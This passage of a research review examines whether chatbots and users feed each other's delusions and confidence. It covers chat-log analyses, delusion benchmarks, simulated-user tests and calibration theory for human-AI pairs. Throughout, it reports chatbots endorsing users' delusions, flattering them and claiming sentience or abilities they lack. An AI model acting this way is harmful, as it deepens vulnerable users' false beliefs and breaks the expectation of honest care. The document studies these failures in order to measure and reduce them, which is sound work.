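| Model to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 4.0 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 3.0 |

More than three-quarters of the user's effect on the model has decayed by the time the model replies, so it is much smaller in practice than the figure of 5.68 suggests.

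For a typical participant, if neither party has endorsed a delusion yet, the model has about a 7% chance of endorsing one in its next message, and the user about 5%. Once the user endorses one, the model's chance rises to 21%. If the model does endorse it, the user's chance of doing so again is about 16%, compared with 10% if the model had not. If the user then drops the subject, the model's next reply still has a 21% chance of endorsing a delusion, compared with 9% without the effect of its own previous reply.

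Mehta and colleagues conclude that users cause sharp, brief increases and chatbots sustain them. The claim about chatbots rests mainly on the model's effect on itself. A single endorsement by the user has more total effect on the model (1.6) than one by the model has on the user (0.9). But the model's accumulated influence on the user was higher on average (0.38) than the user's on the model (0.24), partly because the models endorsed delusions almost twice as often as users did.

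To test for a loop, they refitted the equations without the path from model to user. The full version fitted the data significantly better (χ² = 2,988, with three degrees of freedom), but with about 181,000 user messages, even a small improvement would be highly significant. Including the model-to-user path made the actual label of a user's message only about 0.8% more probable on average.

### Whether the loop would keep growing

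As with two parties who each become more certain because the other is, endorsements will keep increasing only if the effects build up faster than they fade. One can roughly check this with the published figures by replacing each message with its average effect and calculating where a very long chat would settle.

| Participant | Model's messages that endorse | User's messages that endorse |
|---|---|---|
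| Average baselines | 12% | 6% |
| Both baselines one standard deviation higher | 97% | 77% |
| The same, without the model-to-user path | 90% | 20% |

For an average participant, one endorsement makes others more likely for a while, but the endorsements eventually stop. With somewhat higher baselines, each endorsement leads to more until they fill the conversation. The last row shows what the loop would add if the estimated effects were causal. Without the loop, the model would still endorse delusions, but the user would do so far less often.

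The exact percentages aren't very reliable, because the calculation behind them leaves out chance, uses average path strengths for everyone, and extrapolates from 19 people. But they suggest that small differences between people could determine whether a delusional idea fades or takes over.

### Failing to recover from an error

A model's effect on itself is a different problem from flattery, which people often blame for delusional conversations. In these equations, flattery would appear in the two paths between the user and the model. Once a chatbot has written that a user's theory will change physics, it may keep to that claim, just as the models in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment became surer of answers they could see they had given. A chatbot trained to stop agreeing with users could still stand by a delusional reply it has already written. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend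 testing whether chatbots can recover after a bad reply, as well as whether they avoid giving one.

The figure of 4.0 probably overestimates the effect of the model's own words. A user who writes "tell me more" hasn't endorsed anything but is still asking for more of the same, and the equations would attribute the model's next endorsement to its earlier ones. Saved memories or custom instructions could inflate the figure in a similar way, because they affect every reply in a chat.

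In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) ran a test similar to the recovery test. They took 589 stretches of conversation, mostly up to 20 messages long, from 18 people's logs, choosing stretches where the original chatbot showed a particular behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion. Other models then replied to each of the user's messages, with the original conversation up to that point as context. The table shows how often the replies contained delusional material, which includes claims of sentience and of abilities the chatbot didn't have.

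| Source of the replies | Delusional replies |
|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% |

Every model did better than the original chatbots, including GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies. A model rerun on its worst moments will usually do better the second time, and the original chats may also have included memories and system instructions that the test left out. GPT-4o's second run is therefore a fairer benchmark than the original replies. Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than that benchmark, while GPT-5.4 did much better.

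GPT-5.4's result shows that a transcript full of delusional replies doesn't always lead a model to write another. The earlier replies were in another model's style, which may have made it easier for GPT-5.4 to respond differently. Still, each extra 100 messages of context added about 4 percentage points to its rate of delusional replies, even after the researchers allowed for how often the earlier replies were delusional. No one appears to have published results from this test for models released since August 2026.

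### Two explanations for the same logs

The idea of a loop in these conversations comes largely from Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. In their account, the loop starts when a user shares a suspicion with a chatbot whose training rewarded it for agreeing with people. The reply sounds like a confident opinion from a knowledgeable outsider. People with psychosis may be especially vulnerable, because they tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence.

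The comparison with a human *folie à deux* has limits. Dohnány and colleagues claim only that a chatbot can play the part of someone who holds a belief, not that it believes anything. They also point out that chatbots give up their position more readily than people when challenged, and that a user can start a new chat. In a human *folie à deux*, the second person still holds the delusion after the conversation ends.

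The rival explanation is that these users would have followed the same course whatever the chatbot had written. People have long had delusions about the technology of their time. In 1919 a psychiatric paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, and later patients had delusions about radio and television. Nielsen and Osler (2026) argue in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that AI is a new subject for delusions, but that the delusions, such as being a messiah or being loved by someone out of reach, are familiar from many disorders. They still think that long conversations with an agreeable chatbot may change a person's sense of what is real.

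The rival view can also explain why the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's, because they would do so even if the user ignored them. In an invented example, a man who ignores the chatbot's replies has an illness that alternates between equally common intense and calm spells, each lasting many messages. He endorses a delusion in 60% of his messages during an intense spell and 10% during a calm one. His latest message contains no endorsement, but its tone partly reveals which kind of spell he is in, so the chatbot's reply endorses a delusion 50% of the time in an intense spell and 10% in a calm one. His next message will then contain an endorsement 44% of the time if the chatbot's reply did, and 20% if it didn't.

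This is a difference of about 1.2 in log-odds, more than twice the 0.53 that Mehta and colleagues estimated, even though the chatbot had no influence. Their equations also use the man's earlier messages, which would shrink the false effect but not remove it, and they acknowledge this problem. Their method is a form of Granger causality, which tests whether one party's past messages improve predictions of the other's messages beyond what the other's own past messages predict.

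Errors in the labels can create false effects too. The labelling model identified 80% of the user messages that human raters considered endorsements, and the raters agreed with 67% of the endorsements it found. If it misses a user's endorsement but detects the chatbot's agreement, the chatbot will seem to have prompted whatever the user writes next. The model was also given the three preceding messages when labelling each one, so one party's endorsement could affect how it labelled the other's.

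Other features of the analysis probably hide real influence. Resetting every z at the start of a new chat implies that users forget everything the chatbot told them the day before, but the user who kept pasting the same ritual message clearly carried something over from one chat to the next.

Randomised experiments give some reason to doubt the strongest form of the rival view. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, showing people a model's answer and confidence made them surer of their own answers, so a model can affect a user's confidence in ordinary beliefs. But those experiments didn't involve delusions, which by definition resist evidence. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work, so the user's course might have changed very little if the chatbot had disagreed.

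Most likely, some users were already becoming ill and the chatbot made them worse. The logs can't show how much the illness and the chatbot each contributed.

### Endorsement and confidence

Even a perfect causal estimate from these logs would describe what people wrote, not how sure they were. The labels have only two values, so if the driver with the rattle wrote "I think it's the heat shield" and later "it's definitely the heat shield", both messages would count equally as endorsements, and the data would not show her rise in confidence. Conversely, someone who was always certain but began to mention a theory more often would appear to be escalating.

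Mehta and colleagues suggest that chatbots may increase both how much people think about a delusion and how strongly they believe it. Their data are mainly about how much people think about it. Measuring how strongly they believe it would require asking participants to rate their certainty at several points in the conversation, or at least using labels that distinguish "might" from "definitely".

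The estimated path strengths may also describe GPT-4o better than chatbots in general, because ten of the 19 people mostly used GPT-4o. One mostly used GPT-5, and the researchers couldn't identify the model for the other eight. The *DelusionEval* results suggest that the two paths leading to the model are now weaker in GPT-5.4.

### Tests with simulated users

An experiment to settle the causal question would require assigning vulnerable people to a chatbot that endorses their delusions, which would be unethical. Researchers have instead used a language model to simulate the user.

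Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 ten-turn conversations between a user and a chatbot, using GPT-4o-mini for both. The simulated users started with different levels of paranoia and discussed a worrying event at work. The chatbot had one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. This shows that GPT-4o-mini's messages become more paranoid in response to the other party's, but the user in this loop was a language model imitating a person.

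Spiral-Bench, which the AI researcher Sam Paech created in 2025, uses a similar design. The open model Kimi K2 plays a trusting "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 rounds, about subjects such as conspiracy theories and AI consciousness. GPT-5 then grades the chatbot's replies for behaviours such as pushback, flattery and reinforcing delusions. In early results reported in The Decoder, GPT-5 and o3 scored over 86 points for safety, while a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4.

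Scores like these depend heavily on the simulated user. Hua's *AI induced psychosis* (2025) found that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but well with a different set of personas.

They also depend on how researchers reach the chatbot. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 with 14 of Spiral-Bench's opening messages, both through the ChatGPT website and through the API, the connection programmers use. Two research assistants graded every reply in the resulting 56 conversations, each 20 rounds long. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. On the website, which is closer to what most people use, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, but even GPT-5 averaged nearly one instance of flattery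 per reply.

Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 API results for GPT-5 with Spiral-Bench's from August. In August, GPT-5 had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name was the same. A published score may therefore not describe the model currently offered under that name.

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) used a stronger design to study how users affect models. It simulated each distressed user twice, once with a delusion and once without, so that differences in the chatbot's replies should come mainly from the delusion. The 
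size of the effect depended mostly on the chatbot. With delusional users, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusional ideas in fewer than 5% of their replies, compared with 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller open models. With users without a delusion, every model stayed below 6%.

Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages from a fictional man who gradually becomes psychotic, rather than using a simulated user. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, never began to treat his messages as signs of illness. Claude Opus 4.1 went along with him for 20 messages, then abruptly changed its approach at the 21st. A model can evidently depart from its own earlier replies, though this one did so only after the man's messages had become much more alarming. GPT-5.1 recognised that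 he was ill but never advised him to stop talking to it.

None of these tests can measure how the model affects a real user. In Sterna and colleagues' script, the man's next message is the same whatever the chatbot writes. Kimi K2, as the simulated user, does react, but it is already instructed to be trusting, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody has calibrated it against real conversations. In one of their chats, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then kept chatting as it reported being in an ambulance and arriving at hospital. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that delusional language escalated much less when the chatbot's replies took account of how delusional the user currently sounded. With simulated users, such a result shows that the replies affect what a language model writes next, which may or may not hold for a person.

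AI companies could get closer to an answer without putting anyone at extra risk. When an update makes a chatbot less likely to endorse delusions, they could check whether people who were already discussing such ideas then endorse them less often than similar users who haven't yet received the update. If the rival view is right, the users' messages would stay the same even though the chatbot's replies had changed.

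## How to measure and calibrate the pair as one unit

The donated chat logs record what people and models wrote, but not how confident either was. A study could measure this on questions with known answers and treat the person and the model as one unit, with a joint confidence in the answer they reach together. The pair is calibrated if answers with a joint confidence of 80% are right about 80% of the time.

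Calibrating the person and the model separately doesn't guarantee that the pair is calibrated. The right joint confidence also depends on how often the two make the same mistakes, and talking to each other changes that. No one appears to have recorded both parties' confidence after every turn of a conversation, but the methods to do it exist.

### When two calibrated parties make a miscalibrated pair

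Suppose a person and a model answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, giving each answer a confidence of either 90% or 60%. The table groups the questions by how confident the person and the model each were.

| Questions | Person's confidence | Model's confidence | Their answers | Person right | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 90% | 90% | Same | 45 | 45 |
| 45 | 60% | 60% | Same | 25 | 25 |
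| 5 | 90% | 60% | Opposite | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 60% | 90% | Opposite | 5 | 0 |

Both parties are perfectly calibrated. Each is right on 45 of the 50 questions where it is 90% sure and on 30 of the 50 where it is 60% sure, or 75% of the time overall. But if the pair always adopts the more confident party's answer and confidence, it is right only 70% of the time, less often than either party alone. Its average confidence is 76.5%, so it is also overconfident.

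When the person is 90% sure, she is right 90% of the time overall, but she is wrong in all ten cases where the model disagrees. One member's confidence can therefore stop being calibrated once we know what the other thinks.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers every fixed rule that turns the parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer, such as averaging them, taking a majority vote or following the most confident party. It proves that if a rule is never less accurate than the least accurate party, whatever the situation, it must in effect always follow the same party. Any other rule sometimes overrules each party, so one can construct a situation in which it overrules them when they are right.

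Complete certainty is the exception, because a calibrated party who is 100% sure is always right, so the other can safely defer. Even at 95%, deferring is not guaranteed to be safe. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest putting one party in charge and letting the other correct only obvious mistakes.

The theorem shows that calibration alone can't rule out a pair doing worse than its members. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that pairs usually do worse. To do better reliably, a pair needs either independent errors or data on how the two parties' answers and errors are related.

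### Assistance, combination and delegation

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, distinguish three ways for a person and a model to work together:

- **Assistance.** The person decides after seeing the model's output, as in an ordinary chat. The joint confidence is her final confidence.
- **Combination.** A formula merges the person's answer with the model's and calculates the joint confidence. Astronomers have used this approach to find supernovae, with volunteers and a neural network both classifying the images.
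- **Delegation.** A separate program sends each question to either the person or the model, and the joint confidence is that of whoever answers. Online platforms often let a model remove obviously prohibited posts and send ambiguous ones to a person.

### Combining two independent answers

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, developed a combination rule that needs only the person's answer, without her confidence. If she gives answer i, the probability that the true answer is j is

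p(j) = φ_ij × m_j / Σ_k (φ_ik × m_k)

Here m_j is the model's calibrated probability for answer j, and φ_ij is how often the person says i when the truth is j.

Suppose a model is 80% sure that the rattle in the driver's car comes from the heat shield, and the driver is right about such yes-or-no questions 75% of the time. If she agrees with the model, "heat shield" gets a weight of 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 and "something else" gets 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. The joint confidence is 0.60 / 0.65, or 92%. If she disagrees, the weights are 0.20 and 0.15, so "heat shield" is still more likely, at 57%.

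Kerrigan and colleagues tested the rule on two sets of images that people had labelled for other research without seeing these models' answers. The table shows how often each party was wrong.

| Images | Model | Person | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10H) | 6.10% | 4.62% | 2.85% |
| Photographs with added noise (ImageNet-16H) | 11.1% | 9.99% | 6.62% |

The combination was also generally better calibrated than the model. Ten images with known labels were enough to fit the rule.

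The model's calibration affects the combined prediction even if the model's accuracy stays the same. If the model is overconfident, its predictions outweigh the person's and the combination makes nearly the same errors as the model, while if it is underconfident, the person's judgment decides nearly every case. Kerrigan and colleagues therefore correct the model's probabilities before combining them with the person's judgments.

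### How conversation breaks the rule

The rule assumes that the person's answer and the model's are independent once we know the truth. If the driver copies the model, she agrees whether it is right or wrong. Her agreement then adds no information, so the joint confidence should stay at 80%.

Real users probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose the driver copies the model with probability c and otherwise makes up her own mind. The model's 80% gives odds of 4 to 1, and after she agrees the odds should be

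4 × [c + (1 − c) × 0.75] / [c + (1 − c) × 0.25]

| Chance that she copies | Right joint confidence | Rule's answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | 92% | 0 points |
| 50% | 85% | 92% | 7 points |
| 80% | 82% | 92% | 11 points |
| 100% | 80% | 92% | 12 points |

If each turn makes the driver more likely to adopt the model's view, the error grows during the conversation. Measuring her accuracy again afterward would make the error larger. If she always copies the model, she is right as often as it is, 80% of the time on these questions, so the rule would count her as a better independent judge than before and return 94%.

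The error also grows if the pair counts her agreement again each time she repeats it, as when the driver counted one friend's verdict three times. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that a single model's repeated answers may agree because they share knowledge and assumptions.

### Why a combination loses the person's calibration

Even without copying, a combination loses some of what the person knows. Nalisnick and colleagues analyse this by sorting questions into groups. A person or model is calibrated for a grouping if their confidence matches the share of true answers in each group. Someone who knows only that 60% of rattles come from heat shields can be calibrated for all rattles as a single group, while a mechanic who can tell rattles apart can be calibrated for much finer groups.

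Suppose the driver is right 95% of the time about noises she has heard before and 55% of the time about new ones, with equal numbers of each. Her overall accuracy is still 75%, so when she agrees with a model that is 80% sure, the rule again gives 92%. This is correct on average, but the true figure is 99% for familiar noises and 83% for new ones. The rule gives the same figure for both because she says only "heat shield" in each case.

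Nalisnick and colleagues prove that even the best possible formula for combining a person's answer with a model's probabilities is miscalibrated within the person's groups if it uses only those two inputs and the model can't tell those groups apart. The formula can stay calibrated within the model's groups because it has the model's full probabilities. In their simulations, the combined answer had no calibration error within the model's groups. Within the person's groups, the error was 9 points when the person's and model's information overlapped and 14 points when it was independent.

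Kerrigan and colleagues' rule also keeps the model's calibration, but only if the model's groups and the person's are independent given the true answer. Independence becomes less likely as the model improves. If the model already makes perfect use of everything the person can see, her answer adds no information, yet the rule changes the probability when she agrees. Nalisnick and colleagues call this double-counting.

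One study tested for double-counting by making an image classifier more or less confident without changing its answers. On the noisy photographs, where people and the model saw the same images, the best-calibrated version of the model never produced the best combination. Kerrigan and colleagues had found that calibrating the model before combining generally improved accuracy. Both results could hold if the best setting is slightly off perfect calibration, since an underconfident model could offset some of the double-counting.

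A second experiment used pictures of skin lesions, with other models standing in for people. The pair performed best with the best-calibrated classifier when the simulated person saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. When the simulated person saw the same pictures as the classifier, accuracy was highest with the worst-calibrated classifier. Better calibration of the model therefore helps most when the person has different information from the model.

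Nalisnick and colleagues leave out the person's stated confidence because people are often poorly calibrated. They suggest either collecting several answers from her, which would gradually reveal her uncertainty, or calibrating the model separately for each level of her confidence.

### Deciding who answers

Delegation avoids double-counting because only one party answers each question, and the answer keeps that party's calibration. But the program that chooses between them has to identify when the person is more likely than the model to be right. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the program makes the fewest possible errors only if it can separate the questions the person should answer from the rest.

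This becomes harder as her expertise becomes more detailed. A program that could track all of it might have so much information about when she is right that she would add little to the pair.

The program also can't use information that only the driver has. In the example, it gets a written description of the rattle but no information about whether she has heard that noise before. Her average accuracy is 75% and the model's is 80%, so the program sends every question to the model. If it could send familiar noises to the driver and new ones to the model, the pair would be right 87.5% of the time. When the person has a lot of private information, combining both answers is more natural than delegating each question to one of them.

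In an ordinary chat, the user has to make this choice herself. She knows whether the noise is familiar, but she needs a way to judge when the model is right.

### Calibrating the model to the person's confidence

Better-calibrated AI confidence doesn't always help her judge this. Nalisnick and colleagues cite experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people tended to do better when the AI's stated confidence was skewed. They also cite a study by Cao and colleagues in which seeing the AI's confidence helped people whether or not it was calibrated.

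Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, explain how calibrated confidence can mislead even a rational user. They assume that greater confidence in a claim, whether hers or the AI's, never makes her less willing to act on it. The table uses invented figures to show how often the heat shield really is loose, with equal numbers of cases in each cell.

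| | Model says 70% | Model says 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Driver unsure | 50% | 90% |
| Driver fairly sure | 90% | 70% |

The model is calibrated, because the columns average 70% and 80%. The driver's confidence is also informative, because the shield is loose more often when she is fairly sure (80%) than when she is unsure (70%). But when she is fairly sure, the shield is less likely to be loose if the model gives a higher number. This could happen if the model sometimes gives 80% only because she sounds sure.

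Suppose ordering a new shield is worthwhile only if the chance is above 75%. When the driver is fairly sure, she should order one if the model's estimate is 70% but not if it is 80%. She can't do this by following any rule that involves trusting higher numbers more. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many such situations.

Their solution is human-aligned calibration, which requires that the chance of being right not fall when either party's confidence rises. Multicalibration, meaning calibration within each of several groups, achieves this if the groups are the levels of the person's own confidence. In the table, the model would display 50%, 90%, 90% and 70% instead of two numbers. It would need, as an input, the driver's confidence before she saw its answer.

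Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez checked the theory on existing data from 471 Americans doing four tasks with AI advice, such as recognising cities or detecting sarcasm. People did better with the AI than without it on all four tasks, but they outperformed the AI alone only at recognising cities, where their confidence and the AI's were best aligned. With only four tasks, this difference could have many other causes, and the researchers advise caution.

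*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a direct test with 703 participants. Each participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random. They then saw a perfectly calibrated AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. In the poorly aligned version, the researchers biased the visible cards toward red when the pile's share of red cards was below the AI's probability, and toward black when it was above.

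When participants' first guess was not the best one, they were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the best guess in the better-aligned versions of the game. But these versions also differed in how misleading the visible cards were. The cleaner comparison kept the bias in the cards the same and used multicalibration to change only the AI's numbers. This raised the share of best final guesses by about 2 percentage points, with strong evidence for participants whose first guess was already the best one and weak evidence for the rest. Realigning the numbers seems to help only slightly in this game.

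### Other goals for the model's confidence

A model's most accurate confidence estimates may not be the best ones for teaching its user. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely images of white blood cells were to show cancerous cells. They practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time, then worked without it. During practice, some saw the AI's original, overly cautious probabilities, some saw well-calibrated ones, and some saw only its answers.

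Accuracy started near 70% and rose by 3 or 4 points in all three groups, but only the cautious version improved people's own calibration, reducing their expected calibration error (ECE) by 4.6 points. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that people's confidence moves toward an AI's. An AI that is right 94% of the time has to sound very sure to be calibrated, which sets the wrong example for a novice.

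A pair also needs an AI with good discrimination, meaning that its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) derive a formula for how accurate a pair can be if the person uses the AI's confidence as well as possible. The table applies the formula to a person who is right 75% of the time and equally sure of every answer. A discrimination score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

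| AI's accuracy | AI's discrimination | Pair's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.60 | 81% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 83% |

A less accurate AI can be the better partner if its confidence helps the person tell when to ignore it. In an experiment with 110 people who judged which colour of dot was most common, Li and Steyvers found that people made better decisions when the AI's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Measurements of the pair should therefore report this property, called discrimination, as well as calibration.

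### The closest existing studies

*Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (Sheffer, Miron and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to tracking the confidence of both the person and the model. Thirty medical students answered 50 questions about children's medicine and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then discussed questions of their choice with GPT-4 Turbo and answered all the questions again. The researchers measured the model's confidence by how many of ten repeated samples matched its answer in the conversation.

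Across 562 discussions, the initially less accurate partner in each pair, usually the student, improved from 52.6% to 81.5%. The more accurate partner also improved, from 76.8% to 82.7%. Sheffer and colleagues explain this with a measure they call Potential Conversation Synergy. It is the accuracy the better partner would gain by adopting the other's answer at every confidence level where the other is more often right:

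PCS = 100 × Σ_c (n_c / N) × max(0, a_P(c) − a_R(c))

Here n_c is the number of questions on which the better partner had confidence c, N is the total number of questions, and a_R and a_P are the accuracies of the better partner and the other partner. On the 106 questions where the better partner had low confidence, it was right 24.5% of the time and the other partner was right 67.0% of the time. These questions account for the whole potential gain of 8.0 points. The actual gain was 5.9 points.

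For pairs of language models, the potential gain was zero, and the more accurate model got slightly worse after talking. But across all human, mixed and model-only groups, potential gain explained only about 9% of the variation in how much groups actually gained.

The students chose what to discuss and tended to pick questions they found hard. They also improved from 76.7% to 90.8% on questions where they saw the model's answer without a real discussion. The study had no randomly assigned comparison for the mixed pairs, so it can't show how much the conversation itself helped.

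Sheffer and colleagues measured the students' confidence again after the discussion, but not the model's. They took no ratings during the discussion. In one of their sample conversations, a student started with the right answer, switched to the model's wrong one and became more confident. The study can't show whether the student's growing certainty affected the model's confidence, which had started at the highest possible level.

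*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) used random assignment but recorded only the human side. In the study, 300 people planned events such as a dinner party, and some of them were given a fixed AI-written plan. Seeing the plan raised people's confidence both in themselves and in the AI. The researchers had deliberately removed a key step from each plan. In a related experiment, people who chose to see the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended to miss that step. The AI's text never changed in response to the person, so neither experiment could contain a feedback loop between the two.

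### A measurement for whole conversations

A study of escalation in pairs would need to record both parties throughout and compare their confidence with the truth. It could work as follows:

1. **Choose the questions.** Use two-option questions with known answers that neither party finds obvious, so that confidence has room to rise. Randomise which answer appears as option A.
2. **Take private ratings before contact.** The person moves a slider between "certainly A" and "certainly B", which the model never sees. The researcher puts the same question to the model in a separate chat.
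3. **Hold a conversation of at least ten rounds.** As in the earlier illustration of borrowed certainty, a shorter study could end before the user's confidence starts to rise.
4. **Repeat the ratings after every turn.** The person moves her slider again. The researcher copies the conversation so far and asks the copy for the model's confidence, so that the question doesn't influence the real conversation.
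5. **Record the joint answer.** In an ordinary chat the person decides, so the side of the slider she favours is the pair's answer and its position gives the joint confidence.

The slider also allows both parts of the test for unwarranted rises, with option A as the claim fixed in advance.

The researcher should take at least two readings of the model's confidence. In Tran's experiments, P(True) was good at ranking right answers above wrong ones on both turns, but it barely moved when the user agreed. The question should also have the same wording each time. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning changed a model's confidence enough to affect decisions based on a cutoff.

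Joint ECE is the ordinary ECE calculated from the pair's joint confidence after each round, much as Zhang and colleagues' ECE@T does for a model alone. Escalation by round t is the rise in average joint confidence since the start minus the rise in accuracy:

escalation(t) = [conf(t) − conf(0)] − [acc(t) − acc(0)]

Joint ECE needs large samples. With 20 conversations in each bin and an accuracy of about 70%, a perfectly calibrated pair would appear to be off by about 8 points by chance. With 200 per bin, this falls to about 2.6 points. The escalation measure doesn't have this bias, because chance errors in opposite directions cancel out. But overconfidence on some questions can also cancel out underconfidence on others, so both measures are useful. The researcher should also calculate them separately for different levels of each party's initial confidence, since averages can hide the kind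 of problem that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez describe.

### A control that breaks the loop

These measures could show that confidence rises too far, but not why. To find out whether a loop is responsible, the researcher would randomly assign half the conversations to a control condition in which the model isn't told how confident the user is. A program would remove statements of confidence from each of the user's messages before the model sees it, but keep her answer and reasons the same. For example, "I'm now certain it's the heat shield" would become "My answer is the heat shield".

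In this condition, the user's growing certainty could no longer make the model more confident. The model could still influence the user, and each could still become surer through their own earlier words. The table shows an invented result.

| Round | Ordinary chat: confidence | Accuracy | Control: confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 68% | 64% | 68% | 64% |
| 5 | 80% | 70% | 76% | 70% |
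| 10 | 88% | 71% | 78% | 71% |

By round 10, confidence in the ordinary chats has risen by 20 points and accuracy by 7, so escalation is 13 points, compared with 3 in the control condition. The 10-point difference would be the effect of letting the model respond to the user's confidence. If escalation were the same in both conditions, it would have to come from something else, such as the model's persuasiveness or the user's own repetition.

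Detecting a 5-point difference would take roughly 1,000 conversations per condition, assuming about 15% of joint answers change from right to wrong or the reverse. A hundred people discussing ten questions each would provide that many, but the study would need somewhat more people because answers from the same person tend to be alike.

A user who repeats the same answer for ten rounds shows that she is fairly sure of it, even if she never says so. The control would then leave part of the loop in place and underestimate the loop's effect. Another condition could replace her confidence words with those of a randomly chosen participant to measure how strongly such words affect the model.

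Repeated ratings could also change how people think, since moving a slider ten times may remind them to consider whether they are wrong. Some participants should therefore rate their confidence only at the start and the end. Some conversations should also include turns that add no information, like the placebo hints in Zhang and colleagues' guessing games, to check whether confidence rises just because the conversation continues.

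## Ways to exchange confidence without inflating it

A person and a model can both become more accurate by telling each other how sure they are, and mathematicians have worked out conditions under which this happens reliably. The language models tested so far don't meet those conditions without correction, and people probably don't either. Researchers have therefore tried to weaken particular paths of influence between the two by training the model, prompting it or changing what the user sees. No one appears to have shown that any of these measures stops confidence escalation in real conversations, and some can make users doubt correct answers.

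### Aumann's agreement theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two perfectly rational people start from the same beliefs and their probabilities for a claim are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have since seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that both know the probabilities, both know that the other knows them, and so on. They could learn from any remaining difference. For example, if one person has heard the other say 80% and still says 60%, she must have fairly strong evidence against the claim, and the other person should take that into account.

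Suppose the driver and the model both start out 50% confident that a heat shield is loose. The sound of the rattle takes her to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The model has repair records for her type of car, which on their own would take it to 70%, or 7 to 3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the truth, the model should multiply the odds after hearing her number, which gives 28 to 3, or 90%. When it says 90%, she can work out that this figure includes her own evidence. She divides out her 4 to 1, finds that the model's evidence was worth 7 to 3, and also arrives at 90%.

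Both are now justifiably surer than either was alone, and repeating the numbers doesn't change either one's confidence. If she had treated the model's 90% as new evidence, she would have gone to 97%, and a model that made the same mistake with her 97% would have gone to 99.7%.

### Trading predictions until they are close

Aumann's theorem assumes a shared starting belief and perfect calculation, which no user or model has. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace both assumptions with a weaker condition. In their set-up, a person and a model face a long series of questions:

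1. Each sees its own information about the question.
2. The model states a probability, the person replies with hers, and they continue to take turns.
3. They stop when two successive probabilities differ by less than a chosen amount, ε.
4. Both learn the right answer and move on to the next question.

The condition is called conversation calibration. Take all the conversations in which the model has just said 60% and the driver replies 80%. The claim should be true in 80% of them. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers at every point in the conversation, and for the model's replies to her as well. (In practice one groups nearby numbers together.)

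Ordinary calibration is not enough. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the person was right 90% of the time when she was 90% sure, but always wrong when the model disagreed. If she heard the model's answer first and still said she was 90% sure, she would fail the test.

A rational reasoner with a correct starting belief meets the condition automatically. A party without a correct starting belief can meet it by keeping records of how often claims turned out true after each pair of numbers. These records stay manageable because the condition ignores everything before the other party's last message. Confidence cannot escalate between two parties who meet the condition, because at every stage the claims they put at 80% are true 80% of the time.

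The proof that such a pair soon agrees relies on squared error, which the Brier score averages. If the model says 60%, the driver replies 80%, and 80% of such claims are true, the average squared error is 0.20 for the model's number and 0.16 for hers. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the 0.20 change in confidence. So every time one party moves away from the other's number by at least ε, average squared error falls by at least ε².

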